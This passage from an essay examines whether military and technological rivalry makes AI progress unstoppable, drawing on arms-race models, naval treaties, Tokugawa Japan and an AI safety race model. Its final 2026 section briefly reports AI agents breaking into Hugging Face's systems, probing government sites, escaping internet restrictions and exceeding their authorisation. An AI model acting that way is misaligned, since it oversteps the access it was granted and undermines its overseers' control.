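The result depends on whether *k* is larger than *a*, so the same rivalry can level off or keep escalating depending on what a society can afford. If the two hostile states with a *k* of 0.4 were poorer, with an *a* of 0.5, they too would level off at 10. The race can also stop if only one side reacts less. With *a* back at 0.3, a side with a *k* of 0.4 and a side with a *k* of 0.2 level off, but only at 70 and 50.

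This suggests how industry could matter without being essential. A kingdom of peasants has to leave most of its harvest with the people who grew it, so its *a* is high. A growing industrial economy can buy more weapons every year from the same share of its output.

Even the unlimited case falls well short of a singularity, because its growth rate declines towards a constant, making the growth almost exponential rather than hyperbolic. The equations also describe the number of weapons, not inventions, so two navies could follow them for ever by building more of the same ship.

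Richardson said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the years before the First World War. The combined military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and each year's increase grew with the total almost exactly as the equations predict. But there are only four increases, and many other formulas would fit them too.

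The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) thought that talk of arms races often went beyond the evidence. He wrote that some connection between the two sides' forces is only to be expected. He also argued that American officials in the 1960s had usually predicted too few Soviet missiles, whereas arms-race theories claim that exaggerated fears drive the competition.

### The case that arms races are industrial

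*Arms Races*, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), makes the best-known argument that arms races are modern. Huntington defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive peacetime build-up of arms by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting aims or mutual fear. The thirteen races he listed all began in 1840 or later. He allowed that some rivalries before 1789 had been similar, but he thought they were exceptions that usually lacked essential features of the modern kind.

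He says this is because rulers used to compete for other things. In the seventeenth century they tried to accumulate money, which they could turn into military power. In the eighteenth they wanted territory, because it supported the people they needed for their armies. A king who wanted a much larger army therefore had to take a province from someone else. Industry and mass conscription then allowed a state to become stronger from its own resources.

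Weapons also changed too slowly for governments to compete to improve them. Huntington wrote that the sailing ship of 1850 was not fundamentally different from that of 1650. Shipwrights could build a ship in a few months, and a navy could use it for most of a century. Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar was forty years old.

Steam and iron ended this. In 1850 the French launched the *Napoléon*, a 92-gun battleship with a screw propeller, and the British had nothing to match it for two years. By 1858 each navy had 29 steam battleships. The French then turned to ironclads, and in May 1861 they had fifteen built or under construction against Britain's seven. But Britain had more industry, and by 1866 it had nineteen ironclads to France's thirteen. The ratio between the two navies was again about three to two, as it had been before 1841, but the ships were entirely different.

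Huntington's history also shows that rivalry can discourage invention. The Royal Navy's traditional rule was never to introduce anything that would make its existing ships obsolete, and to outbuild any rival that did. The rule made sense because the strongest navy had the most to lose from a new kind of ship. Admiral Fisher abandoned it in 1904 when he proposed the ship that became HMS *Dreadnought*, whose guns made every older battleship, including Britain's own, look out of date.

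Huntington's conclusion follows partly from his definition, which requires peacetime and so excludes rivals who were usually at war, as most European powers were before 1815. He also mentions that Austria proposed mutual arms reductions to Prussia in 1766 and that Britain and France agreed in 1787 not to enlarge their navies, which suggests that these governments were already competing in arms. Another of his thirteen races was between Argentina and Chile, which ordered their warships from European yards and paid for them largely by exporting farm products and minerals. That race needed industry, but not in the countries that were racing. Historians still tend to follow his dates, however, and *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016) starts in the nineteenth century.

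The historian William McNeill, in *The Pursuit of Power* (1982), placed the decisive change in the 1880s. Before then, an inventor usually brought the navy a finished device and the admirals decided whether they wanted it. In the 1880s, the admirals began describing weapons that did not yet exist and asking private firms to develop them, a practice McNeill called command technology. In 1881, the Royal Navy asked for a gun that could fire twelve shots a minute, to stop fast torpedo boats, and manufacturers were supplying such guns within a few years. The firms then needed new orders to keep their expensive workshops busy, so naval building had strong supporters at home regardless of what foreign navies did.

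McNeill described an earlier contest between the French king and the duke of Burgundy in the 1460s and 1470s, in which gun-founders developed siege cannon light enough to travel with an army. The rivalry led to a decade of rapid invention, but the basic design then changed little until the 1840s.

Barry Buzan, a British scholar of international relations, argued in *An Introduction to Strategic Studies* (1987) that the industrial revolution made technical change permanent. Before then, important new weapons usually came at long intervals, and a type could remain useful for generations. Since then, civilian industry has kept producing better engines, materials and electronics, so an army has to re-equip regularly just to avoid falling behind. This supports the critics, because it ties the constant pressure to re-equip to industrial society. It gives less support to the view that rivalry drives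 technology, since in Buzan's account advances in technology drive much of the re-equipping.

### The warships of Alexander's successors

After Alexander the Great died in 323 BC, his generals and their heirs fought over his empire, and several of them competed to build the largest warship. The standard Greek warship had been the trireme, or "three", whose rowers sat in groups of three, one above another, along each side. Shipwrights made larger ships by putting several men on each oar, so a "five" had five men to a group.

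When Demetrius, the son of one of these generals, defeated the Egyptian fleet off Cyprus in 306 BC, his largest ships were sevens. By about 288 he had a sixteen. Ptolemy II of Egypt, who died in 246, had two thirties, and his grandson Ptolemy IV built a forty. According to ancient writers, the forty was about 128 metres long and needed four thousand rowers. Plutarch says it was only for show and was dangerous to move.

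Rival kings answered one another with larger ships for about a century, without coal, steam or organised research. This looks like an arms race by any definition that does not require the rivals to be at peace. Some of the ships were also useful. The historian William Murray has argued that they carried catapults and helped to attack fortified harbours.

But the growth slowed. The number of rowers to a group on the largest ship of each period rose by nearly 5 per cent a year between 306 and 288 BC, by about 1.5 per cent a year until 246, and by less than 1 per cent a year after that. A shipwright who wanted more power had to add men, which meant more weight, less room and more drinking water to carry. No king found another source of power. When Rome and Carthage fought for control of the western Mediterranean, they relied mainly on fives.

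### Hoffman's tournament

Early modern Europe is a harder case for the view that only industry makes weapons improve steadily. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman 2011) compares the prices of guns with the wages of skilled workers and, where possible, the cost of capital, metal and wood. If a gun's price falls relative to the cost of its inputs, its makers must have become more productive.

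| Weapon | Period | Yearly growth in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% |
| Frankfurt handguns | 1399–1431 | 3.0% |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% |

Before industry, productivity in a large sector of the economy usually grew by no more than 0.1 per cent a year over the long run. Even in Britain during the industrial revolution, the overall rate was between 0.1 and 0.35 per cent. Productivity growth of 0.6 per cent a year for 322 years would have cut the resources French gun-founders needed to make a cannon to about a seventh of the original amount. Part of that saving came from replacing bronze with cheaper cast iron.

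Hoffman acknowledges that the evidence has gaps. His comparison of English musket and spade prices, for example, uses only seven musket prices, and the rate for French muskets is too small to distinguish from zero. But prices don't reflect most improvements in quality. He estimates that a French infantryman managed about one successful shot every five minutes in 1600 and two a minute in 1750, thanks to flintlocks, ramrods, paper cartridges and the replacement of pikes by bayonets.

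Many historians attribute this progress to constant competition among European states. Hoffman thinks competition alone cannot explain it, because south-east Asia in the eighteenth century and Latin America in the nineteenth had military rivalries without much innovation. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, he models war as a tournament between two rulers who want the same prize. Each has to pay a fixed sum to have an army at all, then decides how much more to spend. Each ruler's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of the total military force.

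Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed sum is 10. If both rulers can raise troops at the same cost, each does best by spending 25 on top of the fixed sum. Each then has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 15 (50 − 25 − 10), so they fight. Now suppose each unit of force costs the second ruler three times as much. If both fought, each would spend 18.75, but the second ruler would win only a quarter of the time and expect to lose 3.75 (25 − 18.75 − 10). He therefore stays out, and his rival has no reason to spend heavily.

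Hoffman adds learning by doing to this. The more rulers spend on fighting, the more chances their soldiers and gunsmiths have to find improvements. Rivalry kept improving gunpowder weapons where four conditions held:

- Rulers fought often, because the prizes were valuable and the rivals were fairly evenly matched.
- They could raise large sums for war without much political trouble.
- They spent the money on guns, fortresses and armed ships instead of older ways of fighting.
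- They could quickly adopt improvements, including their enemies'.

Western Europe met all four conditions for centuries. About twenty years before Europeans, Japanese commanders discovered how to keep up continuous musket fire by having rows of soldiers take turns. But the Tokugawa shoguns then united the country, and with no rivals left they had little reason to improve their guns. China's emperors collected low taxes, and for long periods their most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of limited use. Muskets in China around 1620 cost between three and nine times as much as in England or France, relative to food, although the Chinese prices are based on one official's estimates.

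Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth reach a related conclusion in a paper that Marginal Revolution's *State capacity and military conflict* (2014) summarises. Once wars depended on money, military competition led cohesive states to invest in collecting taxes but gave divided ones good reason to drop out. Poland is a plausible example. Its nobles would not pay for a large standing army, and between 1772 and 1795 its neighbours divided the country among themselves.

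Hoffman has also suggested that military rivalry contributed to the industrial revolution. If so, the rivalry helped cause industrial society, and the critics have the order backwards. A reviewer of his later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, on the economic history website EH.net accepted his evidence on productivity and found his account of China convincing, but thought the link to the industrial revolution was harder to verify.

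Hoffman's figures show fast progress but no clear acceleration. The highest rates are for the earliest guns, when metalworkers in Frankfurt were learning to cast handguns with less copper, a saving that could not continue indefinitely. Growth in the rate of fire did speed up, from about 1.2 per cent a year in the seventeenth century to 2.2 per cent in the first half of the eighteenth. The rate of fire then levelled off, and British soldiers carried much the same musket from the 1720s to the 1830s. This fits Hoffman's model, in which learning by doing brings smaller and smaller gains as gunsmiths approach the best design that existing knowledge allows.

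### Ten thousand years of weapons

Historians picked ships and guns as cases because something interesting happened with them. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) took a broader sample from a historical database called Seshat. They chose 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres across, and recorded which society held each area at every century mark, which gave them 373 societies between the beginnings of farming and the industrial revolution. They then recorded which of 46 items each society had, such as particular metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications, and combined the answers into a single score.

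They then tested which conditions in one century predicted an area's score in the next. The best predictor was the area's previous score. The next best were the spread of iron and cavalry, world population, having a language related to those of well-armed societies, and being close to the Silk Routes across Asia. Farm yields had a weaker effect. Surprisingly, the size of a state and the sophistication of its government had no consistent effect.

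This suggests that a society's weapons depended more on which societies it had contact with than on what kind of society it was. Around AD 300, for example, small societies in Arabia adopted much of the military equipment already used elsewhere in Eurasia as trade brought them into closer contact with the Roman and Persian empires. Turchin and colleagues think that iron and cavalry were so useful that they set off arms races, since any people within reach of mounted archers had to find a way to defend against them.

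But they did not measure rivalry directly, and they say future studies should. Living near a Silk Route meant meeting more merchants as well as more enemies, so the result could reflect the spread of ideas without any military pressure. World population is also the same for every area in a given century and mostly rises over time, so its apparent effect could be due to something else that was rising.

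The shape of the trend is more relevant to the singularity than its causes. From the fourth millennium BC, the scores of the leading areas rose at what Turchin and colleagues call an "almost linear pace", while latecomers rose faster until they caught up. Linear growth means the percentage growth rate was falling. If rivalry by itself made weapons improve ever faster, the line should have curved upwards over those five thousand years.

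The scoring method may partly explain why the trend looks linear. A checklist records that an army had firearms but not how often they misfired, so it would miss most of what Hoffman measured. It also has a maximum, so a society that already has nearly every item can't raise its score much. The study is therefore good evidence that military technology built up long before industry, but weaker evidence about whether the pace was changing.

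### Arms races between species

Arms races do not need people. In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs used the term for the way predators and prey, or parasites and their hosts, evolve in response to one another. Faster foxes catch more rabbits, and the rabbits that survive to breed are the faster ones, so the next generation of foxes needs to be faster too. Selection is stronger on the rabbits, because a rabbit that is caught loses its life, while a fox that fails to catch it loses only a dinner. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle.

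These races often stabilise because every improvement uses resources needed elsewhere, so that eventually, in Richardson's terms, *a* overtakes *k*. Energy that an animal puts into leg muscle is not available for producing young, and at some point a little more speed no longer makes up for the loss. Forest trees grow tall mostly because their neighbours would otherwise shade them, and they would all get the same light at half the height. But raising water to the top gets harder as a tree grows, and the tallest known tree, a Californian redwood, is only about 116 metres high.

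A race can also end when one side gets too far ahead. Some newts in western North America carry enough poison to kill several people, apparently because the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance. In some places the snakes are now so resistant that no newt there is poisonous enough to stop them.

The comparison has limits, because European gunsmiths regularly copied their enemies' weapons, whereas a fox cannot inherit a useful gene from a rabbit. People can also plan ahead and negotiate. Still, evolution shows that two rivals can drive each other to improve for millions of years without the rate of improvement rising, since running faster does not make foxes evolve faster.

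### When rivalry speeds up invention

Rivalry can keep speeding up invention only if the things rivals make help them invent. The warships of Alexander's successors did not help anyone design ships, and a better musket improved gunsmiths' skills only through the practice of making it. These contests produced more weapons, and often better ones, but left the methods of invention mostly unchanged.

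The clearest examples of military rivalry feeding a loop in which research produces tools for more research come from the twentieth century. During the Second World War, the United States Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate firing tables for artillery. Von Neumann helped arrange its first major job, a set of calculations for the hydrogen bomb. In the early 1960s, American missile and space programmes bought most of the integrated circuits that factories could make, when few other customers could afford them. Engineers later used computers built from such circuits to design aircraft, missiles and better circuits. Military rivalry does not require industry, but this loop did, and no earlier society is known to have had one like it.

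Even industrial rivals have not improved every weapon at an ever faster rate. The Sopwith Camel, a British fighter of 1917, flew at about 115 miles an hour, and the American F-104, which entered service in 1958, flew at more than 1,300. But the F-35, which entered service in 2015, is slower. Its designers focused on sensors and on making it hard to detect by radar, because more speed would not have been worth the cost.

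Costs rose more reliably than speeds. In the 1980s the American aerospace executive Norman Augustine calculated that if the price of military aircraft kept rising at the same rate, the whole United States defence budget of 2054 would buy one aircraft. He was joking, but the calculation shows that Richardson's *a*, the restraining effect of cost on an arms race, applied even in the richest country in the world.

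## Whether rivalry leaves a choice

Cost can slow an arms race even when neither side wants to slow down. Vinge described the opposite case in 1993, writing that the singularity will happen if it can, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He thought a ban would only give someone else the advantage, because every advance in automation brings large economic, military or even artistic gains.

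He applied the same reasoning to safety. Rules strict enough to make superhuman machines safe would also make them less capable, so competitors would prefer dangerous ones. Fisher and Severini point out that he had not used competition in his argument when he first predicted the singularity in 1983. They call it the "competition explosion" and think any list of the mechanisms forecasters rely on should include it alongside the intelligence explosion.

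Vinge gave little evidence that rivalry makes bans futile. The only bans he mentioned come from stories in which people outlaw machines that imitate the human mind. He blamed the singularity on people's "natural competitiveness", but he added that people would still start the process, as a small push starts an avalanche, and could choose better or worse starting conditions. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), notes for a later lecture, he still saw very good arguments that banning research is futile. He also listed "the chaotic climax of a military arms race" as one way a sudden singularity might begin.

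"Unstoppable" could mean that every ban fails quickly, or only that every ban fails in the end. A ban that still holds doesn't refute the second claim, because it may still fail later. To test that claim, we need to know how long people can hold out and what makes them give in.

### Dafoe's conditions

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published a more careful version in 2015 and restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He started from a disagreement. Scholars who study a technology closely, by following its designers, usually conclude that people chose its form, while those who study whole centuries usually find trends that nobody chose.

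Dafoe thinks both can be right. He imagines three scientists who study waves. One measures the wind, another throws rocks into the water, and a third notices that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The first two can explain ripples, but they would be wrong to dismiss the third just because nobody yet knows how the moon could move the sea.

Dafoe explains the long-run trends by selection. A group can adopt any technology or none, but it needs resources to keep going and has to survive its neighbours. If one group uses a new technique to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to copy it or lose resources to that group. Historians have an old saying that technology merely opens a door, to which he answers that military and economic competition "forces us through".

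This can happen only under certain conditions:

- Some group adopts the technology and gains a real advantage in wealth or fighting power.
- That group can reach the ones that held out, with its armies or its goods.
- Enough time passes, because wars are rare and a society can live with a disadvantage for decades or centuries.

Dafoe accepts that most of the pressure comes from people who foresee defeat and adapt in advance. This makes his theory harder to test, because when a government modernises out of fear, a critic can say that an ideology of national greatness produced the fear. He also says military competition has declined a lot in modern times, which by his own theory should leave societies with more choice than they used to have.

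Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. They found that over the past two centuries, countries adopted technology faster when power was spread more evenly among them. This statistical evidence supports Dafoe's account of copying, because states mostly adopt technology that foreigners invented, but it doesn't show that rivalry speeds up invention.

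Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, made a similar argument within Marxist theory, but claimed only that more advanced technology raises the chance that a state or culture will survive. This claim is safer, since backward states have often survived for a long time through luck, distance or useful allies.

One of Dafoe's examples shows how slow the pressure can be. Britain relied on hundreds of small, local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its tradition of local government. In Dafoe's account, the country kept them until the Second World War made the extra cost unacceptable. That date is too late. Parliament set up the national grid in 1926, after the First World War had shown how badly the local system served munitions factories. Britain replaced its preferred system without losing a war, after keeping it for about forty years.

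### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it from 1603 to 1868. In his account, they brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the skill. Then, in 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships to open Japan to trade. He said he would bring more ships when he came back for an answer. Within fifteen years the regime had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

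Most English-language accounts of the lost guns draw on *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that by 1575 guns had proved superior to swords in Japan, and that Japanese weapons may have been better than European ones. Yet after 1637 the Japanese went back to the sword for more than two hundred years. Kirkus Reviews summarised this as history's only successful attempt to turn back the clock. Perrin also thought it proved that an economy without growth can support a prosperous and civilised life. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the book but could not see how the episode proved this.

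Japanese historians have heavily criticised and dismissed Perrin's argument, according to Enomoto, who has studied Japanese gun control. If Perrin were right, Japan would be an excellent counterexample to Vinge, but its gunsmiths kept working. MLIT, the Japanese ministry that covers tourism, describes a gun works at Kunitomo that made matchlock muskets for four centuries, first for warlords and then for the shogun's armies. The ministry's *Guns in Early Modern Japan* adds that matchlocks remained the country's main firearm for more than three centuries.

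Farmers kept guns too. When the warlord Hideyoshi confiscated weapons in the 1580s and 1590s, his men were looking for swords. The wiki Samurai Archives, summarising the historian David Howell, dates the first rules on peasants' guns to 1657. Those rules still let hunters keep their guns, along with farmers who said they needed them to protect crops from wild boar. Villagers came to treat guns as farm tools. They pawned them, and one farmer gave up his licence because his eyesight was failing.

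So the Japanese kept their guns but stopped improving them. They still used matchlocks, which fire when a burning cord touches the powder, long after Europeans had changed to flintlocks. Like Hoffman, historians of Japan attribute this to peace. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a Substack post by lupusyonderboy, quotes Conrad Totman's review of Perrin: "Guns went out of style because war ended." It also quotes the historian Peter Lorge, who writes that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant.

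Tokugawa Japan is therefore mainly an example of a country without rivals. The shoguns had little need for better guns, so the case can't show that people are able to renounce a weapon they need. It also can't show competition overruling a renunciation. It does support the rest of Dafoe's account, because a society that nobody could easily attack stopped improving its weapons, and foreigners who had kept improving theirs eventually forced it to change course. Still, about two and a half centuries passed before that pressure arrived.

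### The battleship treaty of 1922

The naval powers of the 1920s were rivals, and nearly all their admirals believed battleships would decide the next war. The United States, Britain and Japan were building large new fleets when Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921. He proposed that the three countries scrap 66 large warships, some afloat and others under construction.

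The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed not to begin building new battleships for ten years.

The treaty also dealt with the fear behind the race. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, where they would have needed such bases to attack it. Hughes also knew how small a fleet Tokyo would accept, because American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams.

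No international body enforced the limits. Each navy watched the others, which was fairly easy because battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign officers could find. Cost also helped. Britain was deep in debt, Congress was reluctant to pay for more ships, and Japan knew that the United States could outbuild it.

Much of the rivalry moved to ships that the treaty did not limit in number. The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and navies soon built many of almost exactly that size. American and Japanese shipyards converted unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which proved more important than battleships. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. But in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building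 the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

For almost fifteen years, these rivals limited a weapon they all valued. That does not fit Vinge's argument well, because a ban gives an advantage only to rivals outside it, and for most of that time the only navies that could have won a battleship race were bound by it. The ending fits Dafoe's argument better, since the agreement failed once one government decided that it would gain more by competing.

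### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. A 1972 treaty, which took effect in 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but provided no inspectors.

Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded their programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon when he renounced biological weapons, and assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

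Nixon probably gave up biological weapons mainly because they had little military value for the United States. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, a change of wind can carry them the wrong way, and a country with thousands of nuclear weapons did not need them to deter an attack. However, American trials in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas. American officials also had reason to fear that biological weapons would give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten rich ones, and public disgust at the weapons made the decision easier.

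Vinge was right that a rival might go ahead after others had stopped, but this doesn't always force the others to follow. A rival's cheating puts pressure on them only if the rival gains from it. As far as anyone can tell, the Soviet Union gained nothing from cheating, and it collapsed in 1991 with its biological arsenal unused. The treaty is still in force, and most governments show no sign of wanting the weapons back.

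### Missiles that improved because people expected it

Rivals also have to decide what to compete in. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined one such choice, the pursuit of accuracy, in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The first American missiles that could reach the Soviet Union might miss their targets by a few kilometres. By the late 1980s, the newest typically missed by about a hundred metres. This improvement depended on that choice, though on a graph it looks like a technology following its own course.

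MacKenzie interviewed many of the people involved and found that somebody had to argue for every improvement and pay for it. The missiles used inertial guidance, which calculates a missile's position from measurements of its motion, without any outside signal. Engineers at Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were convinced they could keep making the instruments more precise. Air force officers who wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their underground silos had a use for that precision. The navy was less interested at first, because its early submarine missiles only had to threaten cities.

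The expectation that missiles would become more accurate helped to make them so. Officials wrote better accuracy into the requirements for the next missile, and laboratories promised it because they expected competitors to offer it. When the new missile flew more accurately, the expectation seemed justified. MacKenzie described such a trend as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

He used airliners as a comparison. They also carried inertial instruments, but an airline pilot only has to get close enough to an airport to pick up its radio signals. Manufacturers worked mainly on making the instruments cheaper and more reliable, and accuracy improved much less. The laws of physics were the same in both industries, so they cannot explain the difference.

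Rivalry partly explains the pursuit of accurate missiles, since American officers wanted to hit Soviet missiles in their silos. But rivalry did not make accuracy the only choice. For decades China relied on a small number of fairly inaccurate missiles that could threaten American cities, and did not try to match either superpower's accuracy.

Fisher and Severini make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine that can match people across a wide range of tasks. They think that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be mainly because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They quote Altman, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable". They also discuss Mustafa Suleyman, who was running Microsoft's AI division when they wrote. He sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes explains it by the incentives of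 inventors and company heads.

The argument is persuasive about the race but gives less reason to think the machine can be built. Belief can raise money and attract engineers, but it can't make a design work. European princes paid alchemists for centuries, each hoping to be the first to make gold, and none succeeded. Fisher and Severini's evidence is also weaker than MacKenzie's, because they did not trace how beliefs led to particular spending decisions.

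If expectations drive a race, people have more choice than under the selection Dafoe describes, because they can change their minds faster than a society can lose a war. But one company cannot easily leave the race on its own. If its managers stop believing in AGI while its investors still believe, the investors can move their money to competitors.

### When an AI race is dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how such competition would affect safety. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where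 *e*, or enmity, is how much a team minds losing. If the AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Such a win is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It accepts defeat only if

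s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e at most. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The main result is that danger rises with enmity and with the number of teams, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also rises with information. Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 have abilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither knows even its own ability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both abilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its advantage, so a team that knows it is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. The advantage averages one third, which raises the chance of disaster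 to about 67 per cent.

The model does not support the idea that people are helpless, because they could reduce enmity between teams or merge them. It assumes that somebody will build the machine, that safety always reduces speed, and that only one team wins. The teams also cannot make a binding agreement like the one the naval powers made in 1922.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most technologies, including electricity, cars and computers, had no single winner. Edison and Ford got rich, but who came first had little effect on the balance of power or on which countries now have electricity and cars. Similarly, a country can have a stealth bomber even if it is slightly worse than a rival's. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either had one or did not.

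Alexander allows one major exception for AI. If a system could improve itself so fast that a lead of six months became a lead of centuries overnight, being first would matter enormously. But nobody would have time to correct the system's mistakes, so safety would matter even more than winning. He accuses some people of inconsistency because they call AI an ordinary technology when somebody raises safety, then say no delay is acceptable because the country must win the race.

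Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), also compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. Ding and Dafoe make the same comparison in *Engines of Power* (2021) but draw a less comforting lesson, arguing that technologies with many uses change warfare broadly but after a delay, and favour countries with a strong industrial base in them. A country can therefore lose such a contest even though no single date decides it.

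Alexander is right that all developed countries have electricity today, but that counts only the countries that caught up. In the nineteenth century, states without steam power lost wars, territory and control of their own trade to states that had it, and Perry's steamships are a good example. These leads in steam power lasted for decades and involved whole economies, so they are poor evidence that a lead of a few months between two AI companies would matter as much, unless AI can improve itself very quickly.

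Talk of a race can do harm even if there isn't one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) warned that such talk encourages developers to neglect safety and makes it harder for countries to talk to one another. It may also start a real race, which would risk conflict and might give the winner too much power. The "missile gap" shows how talk of a race can start one. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president partly on the claim that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful, but by 1967 the United States had deployed a thousand of its new Minuteman missiles.

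### Slowing down in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies said they wanted to slow down, which directly tested Vinge's claim. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right."

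Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

The promise that Altman matched concerns access for outside evaluators, which doesn't by itself slow AI development. Their access could make a later limit on speed easier to check, much as visible shipyards made the battleship treaty easier to check.

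Some companies had already changed their practices, usually after something went wrong. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it then stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

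OpenAI went further in September. By the 25th it had paused training and other work with its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to incidents that summer, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had got past internet restrictions on 20 September. Three days after the pause became known, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation.

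These decisions are better evidence than the statements, because they delayed real work while competitors were free to carry on. They still don't show that a company will give up a useful advantage. A model that does not stay within its limits is a danger to the company selling it, so OpenAI may have had good commercial reasons to hold it back. Nixon's decision was similar, because the weapons he gave up were of doubtful value to the United States.

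Other conduct fits Vinge better. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading team behaves similarly in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, where it takes few safety precautions when its lead is narrow. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, though with restricted access at first.

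Governments mostly made statements. President Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. The same day, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

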